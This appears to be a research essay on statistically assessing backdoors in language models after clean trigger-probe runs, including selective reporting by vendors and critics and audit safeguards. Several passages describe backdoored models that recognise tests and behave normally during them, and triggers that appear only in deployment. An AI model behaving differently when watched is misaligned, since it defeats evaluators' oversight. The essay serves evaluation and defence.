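The test records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor in a self-driving car that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Some logs record which kind of error occurred, and others only count errors. If there are no errors, the missing detail doesn't change the worst-case result. But after one error following roughly 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who used the type of error could need about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain the same confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignored it. Ignoring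 the type of error therefore made the assessment dangerously optimistic, even though both assessors used worst-case priors.

Some missing details about trigger probes matter even when there are no hits. A report of "300 clean probes" is consistent with every row of the table above, and with posteriors from 0.10% to 1.8%.

### Probes that differ from real use

Independent probes can still come from the wrong population. As Kaur argues, a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another unless the assessor adds an assumption that links the two distributions.

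A simple way to relate test results to actual use is to assume that no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as among the probes. The hit rate in use is then at most c times the hit rate in testing. After 300 independent clean probes, the 95% upper bound on the hit rate in testing is about 1%. The bound for actual use is then about 5% if c is 5, and about 100%, which is useless, if c is 100. If users enter a phrase that could never appear in a probe, no finite c satisfies the assumption.

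Kaur measured the gap between tests and ordinary use by comparing two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a similarity score based on word frequencies, the test prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. This shows that the sets don't represent ordinary traffic, but they might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Small differences in wording can matter too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless rewrites of a query could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

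A link that holds today may also fail later. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods without a significant software update or a change in operating conditions.

Some triggers may exist only in deployment, such as a date after the model's release or the exact format in which a company's software passes documents to the model. Probes that omit these features have zero coverage of such triggers, so the backdoors are unreachable in the sense described earlier.

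A model that recognises tests creates the same problem even if its trigger is not unusual. Suppose a backdoored model has a 90% chance of recognising a test, and behaves normally whenever it does. If recognition is independent for each probe, the hit rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and 300 clean probes leave a 1.5% probability of a backdoor. If recognition depends on something all the probes share, such as the tester's account, there is a 90% chance that the whole run is uninformative. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.049, or 0.905, and the posterior is 1.8%.

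Positive controls can hide this weakness. Kaur points out that if the suspect model recognises tests and the control model doesn't, the hit rate measured on the control overstates the rate for the suspect. Adding other kinds of test may not help much. If the model switches to a single cautious policy whenever it detects testing, all the tests together can reveal only the behaviour that policy allows.

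### When the assessor can ignore how the probes were chosen

Non-random choice is sometimes harmless. The probability of a complete record of probes and results is a product, with two factors for each probe:

P(tester picks this probe, given what came before) × P(this result, given the probe and the hypothesis)

If the tester picks each probe using only the earlier probes and their reported results, the probability of picking those probes is the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, so it cancels from the likelihood ratio. Donald Rubin set out the general condition for this in a 1976 paper on missing data, which here means the results of the probes that nobody ran. Statisticians call a selection process that meets the condition "ignorable".

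So a red-teamer who gets a strange answer about a date, and then asks twenty more questions about dates, has done nothing to bias the likelihood ratio. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, rely on the same principle when they let earlier results decide which prompt to run next. Their posterior remains valid. (The earlier argument about stopping rules is a special case, in which the choice is whether to run another probe at all.)

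The condition fails if the choice of probes depends on hidden knowledge of the trigger, which can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a benchmark's maintainers deleted prompts that had produced garbled replies from an earlier version of the model, because they thought the prompts were faulty. If that version had the same backdoor, they may have deleted the prompts that would have exposed it. An assessor who thinks there is a 50% chance that this happened should use a likelihood ratio of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049, or 0.52, which gives a posterior of 1.1%.

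Even if an analysis ignores how the probes were selected, the likelihood ratio still has to use the hit rates of the probes the tester actually ran, not the hit rate of a random sample. If 250 of 300 probes were about dates and none of the 300 set off a backdoor, the result is strong evidence against a date trigger but weak evidence against any other kind.

### Choosing where to search first

A tester with useful beliefs about the trigger can do better than random sampling. Planners who use Bayesian search theory to look for lost ships and aircraft first divide the area into regions. For each region, they estimate the probability that it contains the object and the probability that one search would find the object if it is there. They search the region where the product of the two is largest, lower its probability of containing the object if they find nothing, and compare the regions again.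 If some searches take more effort than others, they divide each product by the effort required.

Suppose a backdoor's trigger is either an unusual phrase, with probability 0.7, or a topic, with probability 0.3. A probe aimed at phrases has a 0.001 chance of a hit if the trigger is a phrase, and a probe aimed at topics has a 0.01 chance if the trigger is a topic. If the model has a backdoor, the next probe gives a hit with probability 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007 if aimed at phrases and 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 if aimed at topics. The tester should therefore begin with topics, even though the trigger is more likely to be a phrase.

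Each clean topic probe multiplies the topic figure by 0.99. The tester should switch to phrase probes once 0.003 × 0.99^k falls below the phrase figure of 0.0007, which happens after 145 clean probes. By then the probability that the trigger is a topic, if there is a backdoor, has fallen from 30% to 9%. Clean phrase probes slowly lower the phrase figure too, so the best plan from then on is about ten phrase probes for every topic probe.

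| Plan | Chance of finding a backdoor in 100 probes | In 300 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases only | 6.7% | 18.2% |
| Topics only | 19.0% | 28.5% |
| 70% phrases, 30% topics | 12.5% | 31.1% |
| Best order | 19.0% | 33.1% |

The search order matters most when there are few probes. With 100 probes, the best plan finds 50% more backdoors than a plan that divides the probes by plausibility. With 300 probes the advantage is small, and the posterior after a clean run is 1.35% under the best plan and 1.39% under the other. Both are far above the running example's 0.10%, because the more plausible kind of trigger is hard to hit. The calculation also assumes that the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are correct, and a tester who gets them wrong may search the wrong family first.

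### Estimating rare behaviour with fewer samples

Several recent methods estimate the probability of rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear in ordinary sampling. Most study a single prompt, so only the model's reply is random. Angell and colleagues show that testing one reply per prompt can miss rare behaviour. They gave safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely reply, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples.

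To need fewer samples, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies common, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half the altered model's replies were harmful, and each was 5,000 times less probable under the original, the estimate would be 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

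*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. The method periodically moves the sampling budget towards partly written replies that look more likely to end in the rare behaviour.

These methods could help if a backdoor rarely fires even when its trigger is present. Suppose one of the 300 probes contains the trigger, but the backdoor fires only once in 10,000 tries. Running each probe once would almost certainly miss it, while 500 samples per probe from a suitably altered model might reveal it. The assessor would need the model's weights and some idea of the harmful behaviour, and one of the probes would still have to contain the trigger.

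Collecting realistic examples of a rare behaviour is harder than estimating its probability. In *PosteriorBench* (November 2026), Xun, Johnson and colleagues sampled a billion short replies from a small Qwen model and set 21 tasks on behaviours with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A method had to produce the behaviour often while keeping its examples typical of the original model. No method did both with little compute. Prompting and other methods that needed no training stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on genuine examples caught up only after about a million, because finding one example of the rarest behaviours takes around 100,000 replies. Every method did worse on two more complicated behaviours that a language model had to judge.

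In principle, the same approach could sample prompts as well as replies, using a language model to imitate users. Xun and colleagues note that the resulting examples would show which prompts trigger the behaviour. This would suit a backdoor search much better, but their benchmark includes only fixed prompts.

Low-probability estimation, which Wu and Hilton formalised in 2025, estimates how often random inputs make a model choose one particular token as its next output. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu tested methods for this in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using models with one to four layers and probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They compared the estimates with reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight distributions.

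Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, it might reach a probability of 1 in a billion in nine stages, with one candidate in ten surviving each stage. The candidates are sets of internal activations rather than texts, and at each stage the method copies the survivors and varies the copies. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered than those of the strongest rival method, which tended to overestimate. Methods that searched for actual input texts often found none that triggered the behaviour and returned an estimate of zero, which an assessor could easily mistake for evidence that the behaviour is absent. Searching activations avoids this problem, but the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text, and Parulekar and Liu do not offer their estimates as safety guarantees.

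Without access to the model's internals, Kher and colleagues give each prompt in a fixed set its own Beta distribution for the probability that it produces a given behaviour. After every reply, they pick the next prompt to most reduce their expected uncertainty about how many prompts have a probability above a chosen threshold. Compared with taking the prompts in turn, this needed 43% to 44% fewer replies on two tests of AI agents and over 50% fewer on a test of conversation. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it needed just as many replies at the main threshold of 95%, because the model refused nearly all the requests. A run of trigger probes that reveals no backdoor behaviour is a similar case, since no prompt stands out as worth repeating.

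The methods differ in what a tester must have before starting:

| Method | What varies | What the tester needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to a given prompt | The model's internals, examples of safe and unsafe text, and a judge of harm |
| Liu and colleagues | Replies to a given prompt | A target behaviour and a way to tell which partial replies look promising |
| Xun and colleagues | Replies to a given prompt | A checker for a known behaviour, and the probability the model gives each reply |
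| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs from a stated distribution | The model's internals and the exact output token |
| Kher and colleagues | Replies to a fixed set of prompts | The set of prompts and a judge |

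## What if the party choosing the probes wants a particular answer?

A company that sells a model wants the probes to find no backdoor, while a competitor or critic may hope they find one. Either can usually decide which probes to run and which results to publish. A tester who reports every result and chooses each probe based only on earlier reported results does not bias the likelihood ratio. An interested party may omit results or choose probes using knowledge it doesn't disclose.

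The assessor then has only a report to go on, and the likelihood in Bayes' rule is the probability of receiving that report. For each hypothesis H (a backdoor or none), it is a sum over every complete record of probes and results that could lie behind the report:

P(report | H) = sum over complete records of P(record | H) × P(report | record, H)

The selection rule affects both factors because it influences which probes end up in the record and determines how likely a given record is to lead to this report. An assessor who simply multiplies the likelihood ratios of the listed results assumes that the tester did not know the trigger and would have reported every result.

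### A vendor's clean run

Suppose a model's vendor sends the assessor results from 300 probes, all clean. A vendor who planted a backdoor knows the trigger and can keep it out of every probe. The assessor would therefore get a clean report whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the report's likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a backdoor stays at 2%, even if the vendor sends 300,000 clean results.

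A vendor who does not know the trigger can get the same result by running 3,000 probes and reporting only 300 clean ones. With a hit rate of 0.01, a backdoored model gives about 30 hits and 2,970 clean results, so the vendor has more than enough clean results to report. The probability of a backdoor again stays at 2%.

Even a few spare probes are enough to let the vendor hide hits. The table assumes that the vendor drops hits and reports 300 clean probes whenever it can, and that the assessor knows how many probes the vendor ran.

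| Probes run | Likelihood ratio of a report of 300 clean probes | Probability of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.10% |
| 301 | 0.20 | 0.40% |
| 303 | 0.64 | 1.3% |
| 305 | 0.91 | 1.8% |
| 310 | 1.00 | 2.0% |

A backdoored model produces about three hits in 300 probes, so a vendor who can discard five results can usually discard every hit. Discarding whole batches works less well. A vendor who runs ten batches of 300 on a backdoored model has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch to report. After such a report, the probability of a backdoor is 0.80%.

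Assessors rarely know whether a vendor has done any of this. Let s be the probability that a vendor with a backdoored model would have produced a clean report whatever honest probing would have found. Then:

likelihood ratio = s + (1 − s) × 0.99^300

If the chance of selection, s, is 30%, the ratio is 0.33 and the probability of a backdoor is 0.68%, the same as when the probes could not reach 30% of backdoors. Even a 5% chance of selection doubles the probability of a backdoor, from 0.10% to 0.20%.

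The value of s describes vendors whose models have backdoors, and these vendors may be less honest than vendors in general. Suppose half of the 2% prior comes from backdoors the vendor planted and would avoid probing, and half from backdoors outsiders planted without the vendor's knowledge. If the vendor reports honestly apart from avoiding its own trigger, the ratio is 0.52 and the posterior is 1.1%. About 95% of that 1.1% belongs to backdoors the vendor planted. A vendor's own probes are therefore evidence almost entirely against backdoors it does not know about.

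### A critic's single hit

Now suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.001 and a critic reports one hit. If the critic ran only one probe, the hit has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 17%. But the critic may have kept probing until one hit, for up to 3,000 probes, without disclosing how many it took. A search that long is practically certain to produce a hit if the model has a backdoor, and has a 95% chance of producing one through false alarms alone if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.05, and the probability of a backdoor rises only to 2.1%.

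The missing count matters because a late enough first hit is evidence against a backdoor. If the critic disclosed that the first hit came on probe k, the likelihood ratio would be 10 × (0.99/0.999)^(k−1), which falls below 1 after about 255 clean probes.

An assessor who is unsure what the critic did cannot simply average the ratios of 10 and 1.05. The correct method is to average the probability of the report under each hypothesis and then divide. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the critic ran one probe, and would have kept quiet about a clean result, and a 1% chance that the critic searched through up to 3,000. The probability of a report is:

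with a backdoor: 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199

without one: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0105

The ratio is 1.9, which gives a posterior of 3.7%. A 1% suspicion has removed most of the evidence, because a critic who searches nearly always finds something to report and a critic who runs one probe rarely does. (Simple averaging worked for the vendor only because a clean report was certain if the model had no backdoor.)

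An assessor can correct for selection more easily when a critic reports a hit than when a vendor reports a clean run, because the assessor can investigate the critic's prompt. In the earlier example, successful reruns and a clear dependence on one arbitrary phrase together multiplied the odds by 1,000. The same results here would raise the probability of a backdoor from 2.1% to 96%, provided the critic had not chosen, from several false alarms, the one most likely to produce those results. Rerunning a vendor's 300 clean probes would only confirm that those 300 are clean.

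### Tests that are only just sensitive enough

An interested party can gain even if it must disclose its test's design and result. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor and the judge agree that a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out but must by law report the outcome honestly.

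A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. It incriminates 30% + 70% × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants. Half of these are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge understands all this and still convicts, since convicting is no worse than acquitting on this evidence. Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's posterior probabilities average to the prior, and they do: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%.

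A vendor can use the same method on a buyer who accepts a model only if the probability of a backdoor is 1% or less. The prior is 2%, so without a test the buyer would reject every model. A perfect test would pass 98% of models. The best test for the vendor passes every untampered model and 49.5% of backdoored ones, or 99% of all models. A model that passes has exactly a 1% probability of a backdoor, so the buyer accepts it. Of every 1,000 models, the buyer accepts 980 untampered ones and about ten with backdoors.

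The vendor can build this test from ordinary probes. With a hit rate of 0.01, a backdoored model passes 70 probes 49.5% of the time, so a vendor who wants to satisfy this buyer will run 70 probes and stop. If the buyer's limit were 0.1%, the shortest sufficient test would be the running example's 300 probes. If the limit were 3%, the buyer would already accept the model untested, and the vendor would do best to run no probes.

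A short test is easy to recognise, but the vendor could instead run 300 probes with a hit rate of only 0.23%, by choosing a less attentive judge or probes that are less likely to contain the trigger. This test misses as many backdoors as the 70 probes do. A buyer who assumed a hit rate of 1% would believe that the probability of a backdoor had fallen to 0.10%, when it was really 1%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would let the persuader gain more from a rational listener who understands what the persuader is doing. Such a buyer with a 1% limit will therefore accept at most about 99% of models, however the vendor arranges its tests and reports. But a vendor who hides every hit can sell all of its models to buyers who take selected reports at face value, and 2% of those models will have a backdoor.

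Two assumptions of the persuasion model are doubtful for backdoors. First, it assumes the persuader cannot distort or conceal the result once it is known. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this reasonable where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, but trigger probes often have neither safeguard. Second, it assumes the persuader starts with the same information as the listener, which is false of a vendor who planted the backdoor.

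Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, drop the assumption of equal information. In their model, a regulator announces a p-value threshold for approving drugs. A company then decides whether to run a trial and how many patients to include, knowing privately how well its drug works. Hossain and colleagues prove that a looser threshold attracts worse drugs. They also show that a company whose drug is worse than existing treatments will run the smallest trial allowed, if it runs one at all. A vendor who knows that its model has a backdoor would similarly prefer as few probes as possible.

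In this model, makers of bad products stay away because trials are expensive and bad products usually fail them. Probes are too cheap to deter them much. A model with a 1% hit rate passes 300 honest probes 4.9% of the time, so a vendor can expect to profit from taking a $1,000 test if passing would bring in more than about $20,000. A vendor who can steer the probes away from the trigger doesn't need to rely on luck. Hossain and colleagues assume that companies do not falsify results, and suggest that the cost of collecting data discourages p-hacking, which is repeated or selective analysis in pursuit of a significant result. Probes that cost a few cents each would not discourage it. They also find that the usual 5% threshold fits the typical revenues in three drug markets, but that gives no reason to expect it to suit the market for AI models.

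### What silence reveals

Suppose the buyer knows that the vendor ran one batch of 300 probes. The vendor can publish the number of hits or say nothing, but cannot lie. A vendor with no hits will publish, so silence means at least one hit, which proves a backdoor if false alarms are impossible. If false alarms are possible, a vendor with one hit will also publish, to avoid being mistaken for a vendor with several. The same reasoning applies to a vendor with two hits, and so on, until only a vendor with the worst possible result has no reason to publish. Grossman and Milgrom each published this argument in 1981.

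The argument depends on the buyer knowing that the vendor has evidence. As Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, recounts, Dye showed in 1985 that a party who might have nothing to disclose can hide bad results by blending in with those who really have none. Let r be the probability that the vendor ran the 300 probes, whether or not the model has a backdoor. If the vendor publishes only a clean run, and the probes give no false alarms, then:

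likelihood ratio of silence = 1 + 0.951 × r/(1 − r)

| Chance that the vendor ran the probes | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.8% |
| 90% | 9.6 | 16% |
| 99% | 95 | 66% |
| 100% | unlimited | 100% |

Whether a vendor benefits from staying silent about its tests depends on the highest probability of a backdoor the buyer will accept. A buyer who requires a probability below 1% will reject a silent vendor in every row of the table, so a vendor with hits has to find a way to report a clean run. If the limit is 5%, the buyer will accept a silent vendor's model as long as they think there is less than about a 62% chance that the vendor tested it.

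A critic's silence is evidence against a backdoor. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hostile competitor ran 3,000 probes, that it would have published any hit, and that the probes give no false alarms. If the model had a backdoor with a hit rate of 0.01, the probes would almost certainly have found it. Hearing nothing therefore halves the odds, and the probability of a backdoor falls from 2% to 1%.

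Gao extends the problem to senders with large amounts of data. The reader can check that the submitted observations are genuine, but not whether any are missing, and does not know how many the sender began with. A sender with bad news drops observations until the rest look like the natural data of a better case. This leaves a smaller dataset, and the reader can see its size. Senders with a lot of data and bad news gain from this, while honest senders with little data lose, because readers suspect that their small, favourable datasets are what remains of larger ones. If the reader knew exactly how much data each sender had, the deception would fail for every sender.

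A vendor whose model misbehaved in half of all probes would have to discard half of its data to appear innocent. With a backdoor that has a hit rate of 0.01, the vendor discards only 1%, so the assessor would need to know the number of probes to within about 1% to notice. Gao also assumes that the sender learns the truth from any amount of data, but a vendor with 300 clean probes may not know whether its model has a backdoor.

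### When anticipated selection helps the reader

Selection does not always weaken evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) finds that the highest results from a large sample are sometimes more informative than the same number of random results.

In a simple case from the working paper by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), an evaluator sees a single observation, equal to the true effect of a treatment plus random noise. A researcher who wants approval takes several observations and reports only the highest. The evaluator knows how many were taken and raises the standard for approval accordingly. The evaluator then makes better decisions than with one random observation if the noise is normally distributed, worse ones if it is exponential, and equally good ones if it follows a Gumbel distribution. In the Gumbel case, the researcher has wasted the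 resources spent on the extra observations.

Roughly speaking, the evaluator can allow for the average boost from selection, so the important quantity is how much the selected result still varies. Taking the highest of ten draws instead of a single draw lowers the standard deviation from 1 to 0.59 if the draws are normal, but raises it from 1 to 1.24 if they are exponential.

Di Tillio and colleagues add that uncertainty about the number of observations tends to hurt the evaluator. They also describe cases where the evaluator should tolerate selection, because being able to select encourages the researcher to collect more data. Selection can even help an evaluator who strongly favours rejection and does not anticipate it, since the resulting approvals may include more good treatments than bad ones.

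The favourable results do not carry over to trigger probes. In the treatment example, the true effect shifts every observation, so even the most favourable one contains some information about it. A backdoor affects only probes that contain the trigger, so the best 300 of 3,000 probes are all clean whether or not the model has a backdoor, and no adjustment by the assessor can recover what the vendor removed. Di Tillio and colleagues note that noise with only two possible values violates the condition behind their results, and a probe has only two possible results, hit or clean.

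These models also assume that readers adjust correctly. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie tested a related 2017 model by the same three economists in the laboratory. Participants playing researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly. Researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate, although in theory it should sometimes have hurt them. Evaluators benefited when they leaned towards approval or were roughly neutral, but lost when they leaned against it. A buyer with a 2% prior and a 1% limit leans against approval, so the experiment gives this buyer little reason to welcome a vendor's selection.

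### Opposing advocates

An assessor could listen to both the vendor and the critic and hope that their biases cancel. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study when this works. In their model, two advocates with opposite aims each control a pool of genuine observations and may withhold any of them. The reader averages whatever the advocates disclose, without correcting for selection. This assumption is extreme, but Cao and Sun cite two recent studies in which people were not sceptical enough about what others had left out.

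In their example, one observation in five equals 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s and the other shows an equal number of 4s, the reader arrives at 6.5. An organiser can prevent this by assigning each observation a fixed share of the reader's attention in advance. An advocate who withholds an observation loses its share. If the advocates have large pools of equal size, the one who favours high numbers then fills a fifth of the available places and the opponent fills four fifths, so the average is 5.

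Suppose a backdoored model has a 1% hit rate, and the vendor and the critic each have 300 probes chosen in advance. They may withhold results but not replace them. On average, the critic publishes three hits and the vendor publishes 297 clean probes, so 1% of the published results are hits, which matches the true rate. If each could instead keep running probes until it had 300 results in its favor, the record would contain 300 hits and 300 clean probes, suggesting a hit rate of 50%.

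Equal treatment gives the right answer here only because both sides draw from the same population of probes. If the vendor knows the trigger and keeps it out of its own pool, the published share of hits will be too low. If the trigger is so rare that neither pool contains it, the critic has no hits to publish, so hearing both sides adds nothing. The result also depends on large pools, because a critic with only 300 probes might find no hits by chance. Cao and Sun find that even when the fixed shares remove the bias, the reader's estimate is less precise than with complete disclosure.

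### Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment

In late 2026, a dispute about the speed of AI research, rather than backdoors, arose over evidence that an evaluator had seen but its readers had not. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

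METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A reader can treat a redaction like any other omission and ask how much more probable it would be if the hidden evidence were unfavourable to the company. If Anthropic would have removed the same material whatever it showed, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing from the redactions. Here unfavourable evidence is hard to separate from trade secrets, because the methods that speed up research the most are also the ones competitors would most like to copy. A vendor could have a similarly legitimate reason to withhold its trigger probes, since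 a published list would show attackers which triggers to avoid.

The case differs from that of a vendor who hides 2,700 of its 3,000 probes, because METR saw the hidden evidence before drawing its conclusions. METR also reached some unwelcome conclusions. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

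Anthropic had even more power over an earlier review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A veto does not by itself weaken a favourable review. If the company commissioned only one review, and the reviewers wrote what they would have written anyway, a favourable conclusion is just as probable with the veto as without it. Similarly, if a vendor can run only one batch of 300 probes and publishes it only if it is clean, the published batch still has the full likelihood ratio of 0.049. A veto matters when no review appears, or when a company can commission several and release the one it likes best.

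In November, a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Anthropic's answer could be evidence about the reason for the redactions. A company that fears competitors has less reason to refuse a private viewing by people who do not build AI models than to refuse publication, although it might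 reasonably worry about leaks.

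## Which rules keep the result usable, and when is it good enough to act on?

An interested party can make a clean run worthless by influencing which probes are run or by hiding any that trigger the backdoor, so an assessor needs rules that prevent both. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes an inspectorate that checks whether an operator keeps to agreed rules but has resources for only partial checks. The operator may want to break the rules and conceal it, which makes inspection harder than ordinary quality control, where nobody is trying to hide the faults.

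### Why random choice matters

The earlier example of 300 topics drawn at random from 1,000 is a case of the simplest inspection game, in which a hider picks one of K places and an inspector looks in n of them. The hider can always avoid a predictable inspector, but an inspector who chooses at random has an n/K chance of looking in the hiding place. If the hider also chooses at random, the inspector can't do better, because any n places include the hiding place with probability n/K. *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (2017) shows that both sides should choose at random when all places take the same effort to search and the inspector looks only once.

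For a backdoor, the K places are the triggers that would suit the attacker equally well. If the backdoor fires reliably, n random probes that all fail to trigger it give a likelihood ratio of 1 − n/K. With 300 probes, the ratio is below one half only if the attacker has fewer than 600 such triggers to choose from.

A probe on the right topic may still miss the backdoor. Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, analyse a game in which the chance of detection differs between locations. Suppose 1,000 topics would suit the attacker, and the judge would notice the backdoor 90% of the time in half of them but only 30% in the rest. If the tester draws 300 topics uniformly, an attacker who picks a hard topic has a 9% chance of being caught. If the tester instead probes each hard topic with probability 45% and each easy one with probability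 15%, the chance is 13.5% whichever topic the attacker picks. Bayesian search theory favoured easy targets, but it assumed that the attacker had not chosen the trigger with the search plan in mind.

An inspector can announce the random method for choosing inspections without revealing which ones it selected. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows how an inspector can move first by announcing a strategy and committing to it. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), if the inspector commits to the right random plan, the operator obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. The operator in this model can count the visits, so deterrence ends with the last one. Similarly, a vendor who knows that the assessor has spent the year's budget could wait and put a backdoor in the next update.

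Deterrence also requires a penalty. In the game in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), violators profit if they escape and pay a fine if the inspector catches them. If an audit has a 30% chance of exposing a backdoor, a vendor that will be audited has an expected gain of 0.7 × profit − 0.3 × fine from planting one. Even an audit that is certain to happen therefore deters the vendor only if the fine is more than 7/3 of the profit. Deterring the vendor lowers the prior odds only of backdoors that the vendor would have planted.

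### What each safeguard fixes and what it leaves open

Before anyone draws the probes, the vendor should commit to the model's weights by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that it cannot remove a backdoor from the test copy after seeing the probes. But the hash does not prove that customers will receive the same file. If a vendor with a backdoored model has a 10% chance of submitting a clean copy for testing, the running example's likelihood ratio rises from 0.049 to 0.14 and the posterior from 0.10% to 0.29%. The assessor must therefore check the hash again on the deployed system. The commitment should also cover the hidden instructions, filters and settings around the model, because any of them could affect whether a trigger works.

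Someone other than the vendor should then draw the probes at random, so that the vendor can't steer them away from a known trigger. But if the vendor wrote the 100,000 candidate prompts and left out the trigger, no draw will include it. Whoever draws the probes could also repeat the draw until the sample suits them, so the random numbers should come from a public source, such as a lottery held on a date fixed in advance.

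A plan registered in advance fixes the pool, the number of probes, the judge's instructions and the stopping rule. Kaur recommends registering the decision criteria too. An assessor can then recognise a vendor who runs ten batches and reports one, or who narrows the definition of a hit after seeing the results. Registration does not improve a weak plan, and the vendor may have helped to weaken it. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) lists six weak points of a regulatory audit, including negotiation over the protocol and lobbying over the threshold, and leaves those two unsolved.

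A complete log of every probe, including trial runs and aborted ones, prevents anyone from dropping hits. An outside witness can hold a hash of each entry to reveal later changes. But an unaltered log can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a survey of public web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. A hash of such a reading is correct but covers only the first part of the page. A probe log could also record a reply as clean because the recording stopped before the backdoor's behaviour began. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the tester excluded and why.

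Gaps in logs are common enough to plan for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators of an incident at OpenAI estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. If 30 of the 300 records in the running example were missing for reasons unrelated to their results, the remaining 270 clean probes would still lower the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 0.14%. If the vendor had chosen which 30 to omit, it could have removed every hit, so the probability would stay at 2%.

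These rules don't show how well the probes work. To measure that, the assessor can mix backdoored control models in with the suspect model, without telling the testers or the judge which is which. Blinding matters because testers may try harder on a model they know has a backdoor, and a judge may read more into its odd replies. If the testers find the backdoor in each of five controls, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss is 45%. Lowering that bound to the running example's 4.9% would take 60 controls without a miss. The mix should also include untampered models, to measure false alarms. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models known to have the capability being tested for, but almost never report how often the test detects it. Controls still have the weakness described earlier, that real backdoors may not resemble the planted ones.

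Having a defender and a critic each choose some of the probes reduces the risk that one party's blind spots or interests determine which triggers the test covers. If each side covers 40% of plausible triggers and their choices are independent, together they cover 64%, and a clean run has a likelihood ratio of 0.36. If both work from the same public list, they still cover only 40%, and the ratio is 0.6. Overlap is likely when both sides use language models to write their probes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. Neither side's probes would catch a trigger that is a secret random phrase.

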